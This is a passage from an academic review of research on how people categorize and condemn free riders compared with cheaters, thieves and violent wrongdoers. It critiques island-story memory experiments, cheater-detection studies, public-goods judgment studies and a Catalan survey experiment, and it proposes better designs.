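Shirai and Watanabe (2024), in *Different judgment frameworks for moral compliance and moral violation*, give a reason to doubt the narrower categories. They asked 1,555 people in Japan to read short descriptions of good and bad acts and rate how much each act had to do with harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. When a computer grouped acts with similar ratings, the bad acts formed only two groups, one rated low on all five themes and the other rated high. Shirai and Watanabe take this to mean that people judge bad acts mostly by how immoral they are, and less by what type of wrong they involve.

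But the participants could evidently recognize the types. On average, they rated the unfair acts 68% relevant to fairness and no more than 59% relevant to any other theme, and they also rated each of the other types highest on its own theme. The grouping method lost this information. When Shirai and Watanabe repeated the study in 2024 with 1,265 people, they found a third group, of acts that participants linked strongly with harm. Violence also stood out most in Study 5A, so the results of both methods suggest that people separate violence from other wrongs more readily than they separate the rest from each other.

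Neither study used the surprise memory test. Their participants knew they were judging moral acts, whereas the students in the island study thought they were forming impressions of castaways. Explicit ratings are better at showing which distinctions people can make, while the memory test comes closer to showing which ones they make unprompted.

Free riders may also need to be separated from newcomers. The fifth firm that arrives and shares in a fund others have built looks like a free rider, but so does any recruit on the first day of a job. Delton and colleagues cite experiments by Cimino and Delton in which people did not want to exclude newcomers the way they want to exclude free riders, even though newcomers also receive benefits they have not yet helped produce.

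### Free riders and cheaters

The free rider most resembles the cheater, who breaks a deal on purpose. Suppose a baker gives a roofer bread all winter in return for a promise to mend the bakery roof in spring, and the roofer never turns up. The roofer has cheated one person, while a villager who eats from the communal harvest without helping has done something similar to everybody. Cosmides and colleagues list "cheater" and "free rider" as separate words for judging character, but Delton and colleagues leave open whether people have two concepts or one. Both take a benefit without giving what was agreed in return, and they may belong to one larger category of defectors.

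The leading research on cheaters goes back to Cosmides (1989), *The logic of social exchange*. She defined social exchange as cooperation between two or more individuals for mutual benefit, and argued that people evolved reasoning abilities specifically suited to it. Because the definition allows more than two people, it also covers the communal harvest, which is one reason to suspect that the concepts of cheater and free rider are close.

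Cosmides tested her theory with the Wason selection task, a puzzle about checking whether a rule holds. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* describes the standard version. Participants see four cards showing A, T, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They choose which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 4 on the other. The correct answer is A and 7, because only an A without a 4 would break the rule. Turning over the 4 doesn't help, since the rule allows any letter behind it. Only about 10% of people get this right, and many choose A and 4.

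People do far better when the rule is about a benefit that someone must qualify for. Given the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's glass. These choices are logically the same as the two correct ones under the rule about letters and numbers. *Reason and less* reports that correct answers rose from about 6% to about 80%. Cosmides explained the difference by a mental ability to detect cheaters, which the rule about letters and numbers does not call on.

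The main objection is that the beer rule and the letter rule differ in more than one way, since the beer rule concerns what people are allowed to do and the letter rule only describes some cards. According to *A cheater-detection module*, people solve the task for rules about what must be done in general, so there may be nothing special about cheating. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a similar objection. Cosmides and Tooby replied, in the first volume of the collection *Moral Psychology*, that the original article reported nine experiments, not just the one contrast he had described. Delton and colleagues add that later work compared cheating with violations of other social rules about obligations and entitlements. They also report that people are good at spotting violations that reveal a deliberate cheater, but not innocent mistakes. If people were just good at reasoning about permissions,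 they should spot both equally well.

Sperber and Girotto argue in *Use or misuse of the selection task* that people choose the cards that seem relevant as they work out what the rule means, before any other reasoning begins. Anyone who understands a rule about drinking ages already knows that it exists to stop under-age drinkers, so the right cards are obvious. On this view, success on the task shows how people understand sentences and very little about a special ability to catch cheaters.

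Research on memory has raised a separate doubt about whether people have an ability specialized for cheaters. If they had one, they should remember cheaters especially well, and some studies have found that they do. But *Trustworthy Tricksters* reviews evidence that people remember whoever violates their expectations. In games where hardly anybody cooperates, they remember the trustworthy players particularly well. *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare* contrasts two strategies, remembering cheaters however many there are and remembering whichever type is rare, and cites two earlier studies that support the second. Rarity can't explain the sorting in Studies 5A and 5B, because each study had four men of each type.

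These disputes only slightly weaken the claim that people categorize free riders, because the island experiments used no cards and did not depend on students remembering free riders better than others. They matter more for the claim that evolution produced a special mechanism for this, because Delton and colleagues base that claim partly on the earlier work on cheaters.

One result from the island suggests that the two concepts overlap. In Study 2, the students were almost as reluctant to work one-on-one with a man who had not looked for food as they were to have him on a team. He scored 3.46 on both measures, while a man who had searched and found nothing scored 4.64 as a partner and 4.74 as a teammate. The students had seen the first man let down a group, and they expected him to be a bad partner in a pair.

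In a simple, direct test, four of the castaways could eat food that they owed to the group, and the other four could accept a fish from one man in return for a promised coconut and then keep the coconut. If students confused all eight men with one another equally often, that would support a single category of people who take benefits without giving what they owe in return. Free riders would then share a category with cheaters, but thieves and violent men could still fall outside it.

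## Whether a scale of severity explains the sorting

The students in Studies 5A and 5B may not have needed any concept of a free rider to tell the men apart. If beating someone up seemed worse to them than eating a lobster in secret, they could have divided the eight men into the bad and the very bad. People divide a continuous scale in the same way when they call some water lukewarm and some hot.

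### The test in the supplement

Delton and colleagues raised this possibility and tested it in their paper's supplement. If students sorted the men by how bad they seemed, those who saw a bigger difference between the two types should have sorted more strongly. Differences in perceived intent had predicted sorting in this way in Studies 1 and 2.

For each student in Study 5A, the researchers took the gap between the ratings of the violent men and the free riders and compared it with the student's categorization score. The correlation was −.09 for aggressiveness and −.17 for how intentionally the men had behaved. Both correlations were in the wrong direction for a severity explanation, and neither differed reliably from zero. Across both experiments, no other rating on which the two types of men differed significantly had a correlation as large as .17 in either direction. The researchers concluded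 that students were probably not sorting by severity.

This conclusion assumes that at least one of the ratings captured the scale that students used. Students answered 13 questions about each man, but none was about how wrong his behaviour was. The closest was about how much he deserved punishment, and the two judgments can differ, since someone might think it very wrong to eat the group's food and still not want to punish a starving man for it.

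In Study 5B, the gap in deserved punishment between free riders and thieves was not significant, so the researchers' rule would have left this rating out of the test for that experiment. But individual students could still have thought one offence worse than the other. The published figures imply that the gap had a standard deviation of about 0.9 across students. If it followed a bell curve, about 57% of students thought the free riders deserved more punishment and 43% thought the thieves did.

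Students on both sides could have sorted by severity without the test detecting it. A student who thought the thieves much worse and one who thought the free riders much worse would both have had a strong reason to separate the men, but they would be at opposite ends of the scale of gaps and would cancel out in a correlation. The size of each student's gap, whichever type the student thought worse, would have been a better measure.

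### What 64 students can rule out

With a sample as small as the one in Study 5A, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of −.09 runs from about −.33 to .16. That excludes .36, the correlation between perceived intent and sorting in Study 1. A true correlation of .36 would have had about an 84% chance of being statistically significant, but a true correlation of .20 would have had only about a 35% chance.

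The result for deserved punishment is even less certain, because the supplement reports only that the correlation was smaller than .17. If it was positive and just below .17, the true correlation could be as high as about .40. The published result therefore rules out little for deserved punishment, the rating closest to severity.

Each student's categorization score also depends on only 16 captions, so luck alone would have given the scores a standard deviation of about 3 even if all students had sorted equally strongly. The actual standard deviation was 3.63 in Study 5A and 2.84 in Study 5B. The scores in Study 5B, the experiment with thieves, varied no more than we would expect from luck, so there was little variation for any rating to predict.

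The result for aggressiveness also suggests that the test was not sensitive enough. Students who remembered which men were violent, but not which of them had done what, should have rated those men as more aggressive and confused them mainly with one another. This should have produced a positive correlation whether students sorted by severity or by type of wrong, but none appeared.

### A scale that everybody shares

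A larger sample would solve only some of these problems, because a correlation across students reflects only differences between students. Suppose every student rated the violent men exactly half a point worse than the free riders, and sorted the men for that reason alone. Because the gap would be the same for everyone, it could not correlate with how strongly each student sorted, even though severity explained all of the sorting.

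The average gap varied between experiments, though, so we can check whether students sorted more strongly in experiments where they saw a bigger difference in severity. This table orders the six experiments by the gap in deserved punishment.

| Experiment | Men compared | Gap in deserved punishment | Average categorization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | Idle men and unlucky men | 1.11 | 3.65 |
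| Study 1 | Men who ate food and men who lost it | 0.94 | 3.40 |
| Study 5A | Violent men and free riders | 0.32 | 2.02 |
| Study 5B | Free riders and thieves | 0.16 | 1.62 |
| Study 4 | Men who lost food and men who found none | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Study 3 | Men who lost food and men who lost their own things | 0.01 | 2.55 |

Except in Study 3, the scores fall as the gap narrows, as they should if students were sorting by severity. But the free rider strategy rule predicts a similar order, with strong splits in Studies 1 and 2, weaker ones when all the men are guilty, and none in Study 4. This pattern therefore does not favour either explanation, and severity could still explain the sorting.

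Severity can't explain all of the sorting. Students in Study 3 thought the two groups of careless men equally undeserving of punishment and still sorted them, apparently by competence. Study 5B is also hard to explain by severity. The gap in deserved punishment was about a sixth of the gap in Study 1, but the categorization score was nearly half as high as in Study 1. Forgetting may have shrunk the gap, because students gave their ratings after they had lost track of who did what. Still, if severity explains the sorting, a very small difference in severity must have produced a fairly clear split.

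### Making the wrongs equally bad first

A better approach is to remove differences in severity before the experiment, as Landy and Bartels did by matching their types of violation for average wrongness. They ran five preliminary studies, in which a total of 1,267 people judged 244 descriptions of behaviour, and kept seven acts of each type.

Even so, participants linked one unfair act to another more strongly than they linked unfairness to any other type of wrong. If they had cared only about how bad an act was, the type of the earlier wrong should have made no difference.

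In another of their studies, 100 people read about two wrongdoers, one who had acted unfairly and one who had broken a sexual or bodily taboo. They judged which was more likely to show disrespect for authority, and chose the unfair person 68% of the time. The two acts were about equally wrong on average, so judging by severity alone should have produced an even split. When the question was who would be disloyal, they chose the unfair person only 54% of the time, which was not reliably more than half.

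Still, the types overlap a great deal. In the main study, the estimate for two unfair acts (63%) was only 6 percentage points higher than the estimate for an unfair act and one that disrespects authority, but 28 points higher than for an unfair act and a taboo one. If free riding and theft overlap as much as unfairness and disrespect for authority do, we would expect people to separate them only weakly.

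Pushing into a queue, one of their unfair acts, differs from free riding because the person takes a place from people who are waiting but does not benefit from something they have built together. The researchers also acknowledge that their list may omit important virtues, and they name honesty as a strong candidate. Honesty matters here because a castaway who promises to share his catch and then eats it has broken his word. They also matched the types only on average, so a particular unfair act could still be worse than the act it was paired with.

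### Three theories of moral judgment

Theories of moral judgment differ on whether the type of a wrong or its severity is more basic. According to Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph first set out in 2004, people have separate intuitions about several kinds of virtue. The standard list is preventing harm, fairness, group loyalty, respect for authority, and bodily and spiritual purity, and later work added liberty. On this theory, a man who beats people up and a man who eats the group's food violate different foundations, which would explain why students separate them.

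The theory is less helpful for distinguishing free riders from thieves, because both take more than their share and could count as unfair. The man who ate his lobster while injured companions waited for food was also disloyal and uncaring, so his behavior falls under more than one foundation.

The theory also sorts the foundations into two families. Harm, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and purity bind groups together. Landy and Bartels tested whether people use these families when they predict behaviour. After learning that someone had committed a wrong, people rated another wrong from the same family as 11.6 percentage points more likely on average, and one from the other family as 5.3 points more likely. This 6.3-point gap was smaller than the 9.7-point gap for the broad clusters that Landy and Bartels had derived from people's own predictions. They do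 not think this refutes the theory, because it is mainly about what people value. Someone may care little about respect for bosses and still take an insulting email as a sign that its sender breaks rules.

The theory of dyadic morality is closest to the idea of a single scale. It holds that people judge acts by comparing them with a mental template of harm, in which someone intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. The more an act resembles this template, the more immoral it seems, though breaking a norm and provoking negative feelings also count. On this view, labels such as "unfair" and "disloyal" describe varieties of wrongdoing but do not correspond to separate mechanisms in the mind.

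This theory fits students' rating of violence as worse than free riding, since a man with a bruised face is a more obvious victim than a camp with one lobster fewer. It fits less well with the piggy bank studies, in which children disliked someone who refused to contribute just as much when the refusal cost the group nothing. Supporters of the theory could answer that people perceive harm by intuition, and that people who already think an act is wrong tend to see harm in it. But if people can always find harm in whatever they condemn, it is hard to test whether perceiving harm led them to condemn it.

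Dyadic morality is a theory of what makes an act seem wrong, so it could be true even if people sort wrongdoers into types.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, argue that people learn to call things right or wrong the way they learn any other category. Their example is "things to pack into a suitcase", a category that hardly exists until someone has to pack, but that frequent travellers can recall quickly because they have practised. Similarly, a child who often hears that hitting and kicking are wrong may combine the two into "causing harm to people". Over time, these general examples form a hierarchy by severity, which becomes the person's moral code.

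This account therefore includes both types and severity, and makes both depend on context. McHugh and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were quicker to confirm that a basketball floats after reading that someone had used one when a boat sank than after reading that a basketball was well worn. The ball's properties were the same, but the boat story made its ability to float relevant. On the island, a story about sharing food might likewise make students notice who contributed, while another story about the same men might make them notice who was violent.

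If this is right, someone who has spent years chasing flatmates for their share of the rent should separate free riders from thieves more readily than someone who has never had to. The evolutionary account of Delton and colleagues gives much less weight to this kind of practice. Nobody seems to have compared the two groups. The explanation from practice is so flexible that it could fit almost any pattern of sorting on the island, so the existing results do little to support or undermine it.

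### Memory for cheaters and memory for bad people

What people remember about wrongdoers can also help show whether they sort them by type. If all wrongs lay on one scale, people might remember only that someone had done something bad, but if they keep separate categories, they should also remember what kind of wrongdoer the person was.

In *How Specific Is Source Memory for Faces of Cheaters?* (2012), Bell, Buchner and colleagues showed 62 people 36 photographs of men, each with a short description. A third of the men were cheats, such as a used-car dealer who sold repaired wrecks as accident-free. Others were trustworthy, such as a cheesemonger who let customers try everything, and the rest did something irrelevant. The participants then saw 72 faces, half of them new. For each face they recognized, they had to say whether the man was a cheater, trustworthy or neither, and to recall what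 he had done.

Participants recognized the cheaters' faces no more often than the others, but were better at remembering what sort of person each cheater was. On a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and corrects for people who answer "cheater" too often, they scored .20 for cheaters, .16 for trustworthy men and .12 for the rest. Even under lenient marking, they recalled the gist of only 9% of the descriptions of cheating and 6% of the others. A typical answer might be "He sells broken cars." Bell and colleagues concluded that people attach a rough "cheater" tag to a face and forget the details.

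That experiment cannot show whether the tag means "cheater" or just "bad person", because cheating was the only bad behaviour in it. Someone who remembered only that a man was bad would have chosen the right answer. But the same paper cites an earlier experiment in which people could tell faces they had seen with descriptions of cheating from faces they had seen with descriptions of disgusting behaviour. This is evidence that people remember something about the type of wrong, though it may not be a moral category. Bell and colleagues suggest that people remember their emotional reaction, and cheating arouses contempt while disgusting behaviour arouses disgust. Free riders and thieves probably arouse much more similar feelings, so people would find it harder to tell them apart in this way.

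Bell and Buchner also doubt that people have an evolved mechanism specialized for cheaters. In a review, *How Adaptive Is Memory for Cheaters?*, they argue that people pay attention to anything threatening or unusual, and that this general habit is more useful than one restricted to cheating.

Several experiments add to the evidence that people remember whatever they did not expect:

- Bell, Buchner and Giang found that people remembered smiling cheaters better than smiling cooperators. With angry faces, the pattern tended to reverse.
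- In *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations*, people remembered cheating better than cooperation if the face looked trustworthy, but equally well if it looked untrustworthy.
- The experiments in *Sex, cheating, and disgust* started from the stereotype that women are kinder than men. People remembered female cheaters better than male ones, and the same was true of women who had done something disgusting.
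- Lewandowsky, in *Remembering Florence Nightingale in your rough neighborhood*, describes a study by Kroneisen and colleagues in which people imagined moving to a bad area. They then remembered kind people as well as aggressive ones.

People may also remember good behaviour especially well. *Evidence for a memory advantage for prosocial behaviors* suggests that remembering helpful people is useful because it tells us whom to approach, just as remembering cheaters tells us whom to avoid.

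These findings are stronger evidence against a special memory system for cheaters than against a separate category for them, but they show that researchers need to control for more than severity. If brawling surprised the students more than greed did, they might have paid closer attention to the violent men and remembered them better for that reason alone. This could explain why the categorization score was much higher for the violent men than for the free riders.

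### An experiment to separate type from severity

The island story could provide a much stronger test if researchers varied the type of offence and its severity independently. Two of the eight men could commit mild free riding, such as napping instead of foraging, and two serious free riding, such as eating a whole day's catch while the injured go hungry. Two others could commit mild theft, such as taking a little cooking fuel, and the last two serious theft, such as taking blankets from the injured. Beforehand, a separate group of people would rate how wrong each act is, so that the researchers could match free riding and theft at each level of severity.

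When a student forgets who committed a serious act of free riding, there are seven wrong faces to choose from: the other serious free rider, two mild free riders, two serious thieves and two mild thieves. Students who sort by severity should blame a serious thief more often than a mild free rider, and students who sort by type of offence should do the opposite. Someone clicking at random would choose the serious thieves and the mild free riders equally often, so the comparison would not need the 3/4 correction.

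The captions would also have to share a topic, unlike those in Study 5B. All the offences could involve food, with free riders keeping what they had caught and thieves taking from the common store. The men should all deliver food equally often, and the preliminary group should rate how surprising each act is as well as how wrong.

The study would need about 175 students, nearly three times as many as took part in Study 5A, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the free riders' categorization score in that experiment.

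Students could also rate how wrong the act in each caption was at the end. Researchers could then check whether each student tended to confuse men whose acts that student had rated about equally wrong. Unlike the test in the supplement, this check compares different pairs of men within one student's answers, so it would work even if all students shared the same scale.

A simpler experiment would use eight free riders, four who kept a handful of berries and four who kept everything they found. If students sorted these men about as strongly as they sorted free riders from thieves in Study 5B, severity alone could produce a split of that size. If they hardly sorted them at all, severity would be a much weaker explanation of the original result, because the two groups of free riders should differ more in severity than the free riders and thieves did.

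The two ways of sorting could also work together. Students might mostly confuse free riders with each other, but do so more often when their offences were about equally bad. Free riders would then be a distinct category with degrees of badness inside it.

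## How condemnation of free riding varies by degree

How bad free riding is could depend on how much the free rider holds back, how much others give, what the free rider knows, or whether the free rider takes anything at all. The amount held back clearly matters, since players in public goods games punish others more heavily the further their contributions fall below the group's average, as Price, Cosmides and Tooby (2002) note in *Punitive sentiment as an anti-free rider psychological device*. To study the influence of other people's behaviour, Cubitt, Drouvelis and colleagues (2010), in *Moral Judgments in Social Dilemmas*, asked participants to judge a free rider who always held back everything.

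### A player who gives nothing

The 538 participants were University of Nottingham students who answered online. They read about two players, Person A and Person B, who each had 20 tokens. A player who kept a token got £1 for it. A token contributed to a group project was worth £1.50, split equally, so each player got £0.75. If both contributed everything, each would end with £30.

Person B contributed nothing in every version of the story. Person A contributed 0 tokens in the first version, then 5, 10, 15 and 20 in the later ones. After each version, the students rated Person B's morality from −50 (extremely bad) to +50 (extremely good). They had no money at stake, so they were judging as bystanders.

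The researchers divided the students into four groups. Two groups read that the players chose at the same time, and two read that Person B saw Person A's choice before deciding. The groups also differed in whether they read about contributing tokens to a project or withdrawing up to 20 each from a project that already held 40. The payoffs were identical, since withdrawing 20 tokens leaves a player in the same position as contributing none.

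| Person A's contribution | A ends with | B ends with | Same time, contributing | Same time, withdrawing | B second, contributing | B second, withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | £20.00 | £20.00 | −8.0 | −2.2 | +7.3 | +8.4 |
| 5 tokens | £18.75 | £23.75 | −17.5 | −8.5 | −20.1 | −11.4 |
| 10 tokens | £17.50 | £27.50 | −19.4 | −11.2 | −27.9 | −18.1 |
| 15 tokens | £16.25 | £31.25 | −20.8 | −13.1 | −33.3 | −24.1 |
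| 20 tokens | £15.00 | £35.00 | −23.5 | −14.8 | −38.3 | −29.0 |

The last four columns give women's average ratings of Person B, calculated from the paper's regression results. Men's ratings were about 2 points lower than women's when the players chose at the same time and 1 point lower when Person B moved second. Neither difference was statistically significant.

In all four groups, students condemned Person B more strongly the more Person A had contributed. Greater harm can't explain this, because Person B's decision to contribute nothing always saved him £5 and deprived Person A of £15. But as Person A contributed more, the amount Person B gained from Person A's tokens rose from nothing to £15, and the gap between their final incomes rose from nothing to £20. The students therefore seem to have judged the free rider by how much he gained from the other player or by how unequal the result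 was. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the two amounts always rose together.

The ratings are hard to compare with judgments of other wrongs. A rating of −38 is most of the way to "extremely bad", but few people would judge someone who kept £20 almost as harshly as a murderer. So the students probably used the scale to compare the five versions with one another. They rated no other kind of wrongdoer, and we can't tell from their answers whether free riding belongs on the same scale as theft or violence.

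### A jump and then a slope

In each group, at least half of the total drop in ratings came when Person A's contribution rose from 0 to 5 tokens, although this step created only a quarter of the final gap in income. Among students who read about contributing and were told that Person B moved second, the average rating fell by 27 points at this step and by 18 points over the next three steps combined.

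One explanation is that students distinguished between failing to start a joint effort and failing to join one that already exists. Strictly speaking, Person B became a free rider only once Person A had put in some tokens. Students may have first decided whether he was a free rider and then judged how bad he was.

However, a single scale could produce the same curve if people react more to the first £5 of inequality than to the next £5. All the students also read the version without contributions first, which may have sharpened the contrast with the next one. Researchers could test between these explanations by having Person A contribute a single token. If students care mainly about whether a joint effort exists, most of the jump should remain, but if they care about the amounts, it should shrink.

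### What the free rider knew

When the players chose at the same time, 47% of the students who read about contributing and 53% of those who read about withdrawing gave Person B the same rating in all five versions. Another 39% and 30%, respectively, condemned him more strongly as Person A's contribution rose. When Person B moved second, 88% and 77% did so, and no more than about 5% gave a fixed rating.

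Students who gave a fixed rating did not necessarily think that all free riding is equally bad. Person B made the same choice each time without knowing what Person A would do, so students who blame people only for what they know or control had no reason to change their rating.

Students who graded Person B anyway were blaming him partly for something he could not have known. Philosophers call this moral luck. Cubitt and colleagues cite Thomas Nagel's example of a driver who has neglected to check his brakes. He would blame himself far more if a child ran into the road and died than if he never had to brake sharply. Some students may have accepted the principle that blame can depend on luck, while others may have reacted to an unfair result. The researchers think emotional reactions explain their findings somewhat better than principles do, but they did not design the experiment to decide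 between the two.

When neither player contributed, both ended with £20, but students who read about contributing rated Person B −8.0 if he had chosen without knowing Person A's contribution and +7.3 if he had known it. They condemned free riding in general but mildly approved of it against a known free rider. Drouvelis (2009), in *Essays on framing, free riding, and punishment*, which contains an earlier version of the study, reports that the approval came from students whose ratings fell as Person A gave more, and that the others saw Person B's refusal to contribute as morally neutral.

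This supports the idea that free riders must have exploitive intent, because someone who refuses to contribute after his partner has refused is not exploiting anybody. It is also further evidence that students did not grade only by harm. Person B could still have given Person A £15 by contributing, but the students approved of his refusal, perhaps because they felt that Person A got what he deserved.

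### Fines for missing a work party

The Nottingham students judged as bystanders, but in real groups the people who decide which absences to forgive have a stake in the decision. In *Punitive sentiment among the Shuar and in industrialized societies*, Price describes an association of 13 sugarcane growers in a Shuar village of 300 people in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The members weeded their fields with machetes once or twice a week and shared the sugarcane profits equally.

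The association's secretary recorded whether each member was present, absent with an excuse or absent without one. Sick and injured members paid nothing. An unexcused absence cost US$2, about what a Shuar could earn in a day as a farmhand for someone outside the community.

The association thus combined a category with a scale. Each absence was either excused or unexcused, but a member's total fines rose with the number of unexcused absences. Over 22 work parties in five months, members had between 2 and 7 unexcused absences, which would come to between $4 and $14 in fines. The association classified absences rather than people. If a single unexcused absence had made someone a free rider, all 13 members would have counted as free riders.

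Price also asked each member how high the fine ought to be, whatever the others thought. The answers ranged from $1.20 below the actual fine to $2 above it. Members who had worked on more days wanted a higher fine (r = .74), so severity depended partly on who was judging. But with only 13 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .3 to .9.

Self-interest might explain this result, because people who rarely miss a work party have little to lose from a higher fine. Price found that the link remained after he controlled for each member's own unexcused absences. But days worked and unexcused absences are closely related, and 13 people are too few to separate their effects with much confidence. The question was also about the fine for a single absence, so the answers don't show whether members felt angrier with someone who had missed seven work parties than with someone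 who had missed two.

### People who have not taken anything

The Shuar growers all had a share in the profits. Someone who neither contributes nor benefits is a harder case. Price and colleagues state that such a person is not a free rider, so if people punished only free riders, they would leave this person alone.

In nine studies on opting out, Delton and colleagues found that people do condemn non-contributors who have not taken anything. They compared public goods with club goods, which only contributors can use, such as the equipment in a members' gym. In the first study, 107 students read about a carwash to raise money for a hiking trip. The money would either reduce the cost of the trip for everyone or go only to those who washed cars. In the second, 112 students read about a fictional African village. The villagers could clear fallen trees from a river so that everyone could catch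 fish, or use the trees to build a pier reserved for those who helped.

The fourth study used real money. Its 65 students each played two games in groups of four, starting each game with 10 tokens that they could keep or contribute. Every contribution produced 7 tokens for each member of the group or, in the club version, only for each contributor. Each student then received 5 more tokens and could spend some of them to punish a group member who had contributed nothing. Each token spent took 2 tokens from that person.

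| Study and measure | Public good | Club good |
|---|---|---|
| Carwash: how wrong it is not to help (1 to 7) | 4.36 | 3.39 |
| Village: how wrong it is not to help (1 to 7) | 4.88 | 3.93 |
| Money game: how wrong it is not to contribute (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 3.26 |
| Money game: tokens spent on punishment (0 to 5) | 2.42 | 1.70 |

The money game figures cover the 65% of students who contributed to the public good. Those who did not contribute spent about the same on punishment in both versions (1.58 and 1.50 tokens). They also thought it less wrong to keep one's tokens in the public version than in the club version, perhaps because they were excusing themselves.

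Delton and colleagues compare the extra condemnation in the public column to the caution of a walker who passes dense foliage at night in jaguar country. An unnecessary detour is a small inconvenience, while an attack could be fatal, so the walker should avoid the foliage even if it rarely hides a jaguar. Similarly, condemning a harmless person usually has minor consequences, while overlooking a free rider can destroy a joint effort. We should therefore expect people to condemn someone who has not contributed before they find out whether that person will take the benefits.

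This explains only the difference between the two columns, and most of the condemnation is present in both. Measured from the bottom of each scale, the figures for club goods are between 70% and 81% of those for public goods. In the club version of the money game, people who kept their tokens could not benefit from anyone else's contribution, yet contributors still paid to punish them, perhaps because they disliked the refusal itself or regretted losing a contributor who would have raised their own earnings.

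The club column is also the better guide to people who truly opt out. In the club version, hikers who skipped the carwash gave up their share, whereas in the public version the money would make the trip cheaper for them anyway. So people who neither contribute nor take the benefit can expect milder condemnation than people who might still take it, but they can still expect some. Condemnation is therefore a poor guide to who counts as a free rider.

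The researchers did not directly compare people who opt out with people who have actually free ridden, and they leave open which group people condemn more.

### How likely the person is to take something

If people condemn non-contributors for what they might do later, condemnation should rise with their chance of free riding. Delton and colleagues tested this in their last four studies, with 668 American adults. Participants imagined belonging to a gardening cooperative whose members could each pay $300 towards fertilizer. The fertilizer would be stored in a common area, and one member, Alan, had decided not to pay. Each study varied one detail in five steps, and participants rated how wrong Alan's decision was from 1 to 7.

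| What changed over the five steps | How wrong it was not to contribute |
|---|---|
| Alan finds the fertilizer useless … extremely useful | 2.83, 2.67, 3.05, 4.16, 4.42 |
| Alan lives 4 hours … 5 minutes from the bags | 3.18, 3.53, 3.75, 4.07, 4.38 |
| Volunteers guard the bags always … never | 3.26, 4.16, 4.00, 3.21, 3.84 |
| Non-contributors may take 1 bag … about 100 bags | 4.62, 4.92, 5.14, 4.93, 5.14 |

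Participants condemned Alan more when he found the fertilizer more useful and when he lived nearer to it. They also thought he was more likely to take some in these cases, and this expectation statistically accounted for almost all of the effect. The researchers conclude that people condemn non-contributors in proportion to their risk of free riding.

However, usefulness and distance also affect how good a reason Alan has for not paying. Someone who has no use for fertilizer, or would have to drive four hours to collect it, can reasonably decline to spend $300 on it. The guards and the limit on bags change only Alan's opportunity to free ride, and neither reliably affected how wrong people thought he was. The limit may have had no reliable effect because participants thought Alan would almost certainly take some fertilizer regardless. That explanation does not apply to the guards, since participants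 did think he was less likely to take any when volunteers were always there. The four studies are therefore at least as consistent with people judging Alan's reasons as with people judging the risk.

Price and colleagues asked a similar question, whether someone counts as a free rider if they would lose more by contributing than they would gain from the joint effort. They suspect that people in fairly equal groups would excuse such a person, but powerful people who want the project to succeed would not. The gardeners partly excused Alan when he found the fertilizer useless, but still rated his refusal 2.83, well above the 1 that meant "not at all wrong".

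The remaining large study asked a nationally representative sample of 923 American adults to imagine a presidential election and say how angry they would be with a supporter of their own candidate who neither voted nor helped. Participants who thought the whole nation would gain more from a victory were angrier. This link was weaker but remained after controlling for how much participants expected to gain personally, which predicted anger about twice as strongly (.23 against .11). Expected national benefits did not predict anger at supporters of the other candidate who did not contribute. People may therefore condemn those who fail to contribute to a joint effort they share without condemning non-contributors in general.

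### How the wording changes the judgment

In the Nottingham experiment, students condemned players who contributed nothing more harshly than players who withdrew everything, even though the consequences were the same. The difference was roughly 6 to 9 points when the players chose at the same time, and 9 or 10 when Person B moved second and Person A had contributed something. Cubitt and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a player who withdraws tokens takes something from the group, while one who fails to contribute only keeps his own.

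They suggest that students saw the 20 tokens in the contributing version as a gift that Person B ought to share, and thought that players in the withdrawing version had to fend for themselves. Students may also have been less sure who was responsible for a project that already existed. Similarly, the island students rated thieves slightly more kindly than free riders, but the withdrawing player was not a thief, since the rules allowed him to take 20 tokens.

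The effect of wording may not extend to people with a personal stake. Drouvelis also ran an experiment in which participants played for money, reported their emotions and could punish one another. For a given pattern of contributions, the wording had little effect on either punishment or emotions. Both depended mostly on how much less the other player had contributed than the person judging. But these participants reported feelings instead of rating morality, so we can't tell whether the effect was weaker because they had a stake in the game or because they answered different questions.

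*From Self-Interest to Collective Good* (Tormos and Nastina, 2026) tested whether moral appeals can make people less tolerant of free riding, using a survey experiment with 2,023 internet users in Catalonia aged 16 and over. The participants were divided into four groups of about 500. One group read that obeying rules makes great things possible, with safe driving as the example. A second read about the volunteers at the 1992 Barcelona Olympics, and a third read about entrepreneurs who succeeded by setting aside some of society's limits. The control group read nothing.

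Everyone then rated five acts from 0 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable): claiming state benefits without entitlement, dodging fares, cheating on taxes, using contacts to skip a healthcare waiting list, and avoiding VAT. People who excused one of these acts tended to excuse the others. But the questions did not include an offence such as burglary or assault, so the ratings can't show whether people see these five acts as a distinct type of wrong.

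| Text | Average justification of free riding (0 to 10) | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 2.39 | – |
| Obeying rules | 2.10 | −0.29 (p = .025) |
| Olympic volunteers | 2.12 | −0.27 (p = .032) |
| Independent entrepreneurs | 2.14 | −0.25 (p = .052) |

All three groups, who read texts about rules, volunteers or entrepreneurs, were less tolerant of free riding than the control group by about the same amount. Tormos and Nastina had predicted lower tolerance from the texts about rules and volunteers, but higher tolerance from the one about entrepreneurs. Each difference was roughly a seventh of a standard deviation, and the choice of text explained 0.3% of the variation in people's answers. None of the differences would remain significant under a strict correction for three comparisons.

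The text about rules did clearly increase agreement that individual benefit should give way to the collective. The average answer on a scale from 0 to 10 was 5.65, compared with 4.58 in the control group. People who agreed more strongly were also less tolerant of free riding, which the researchers take as a sign that the text worked by strengthening people's sense of duty to the group.

But the text about entrepreneurs barely changed answers to that question and reduced tolerance of free riding almost as much. The control group read no text at all, so reading any short story about great achievements might have made people slightly stricter. A control group that read a morally neutral text would have helped settle this. The researchers also did not preregister the study or check whether the texts brought the intended values to mind.

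## Whether free riding is a separate kind of wrong in moral philosophy

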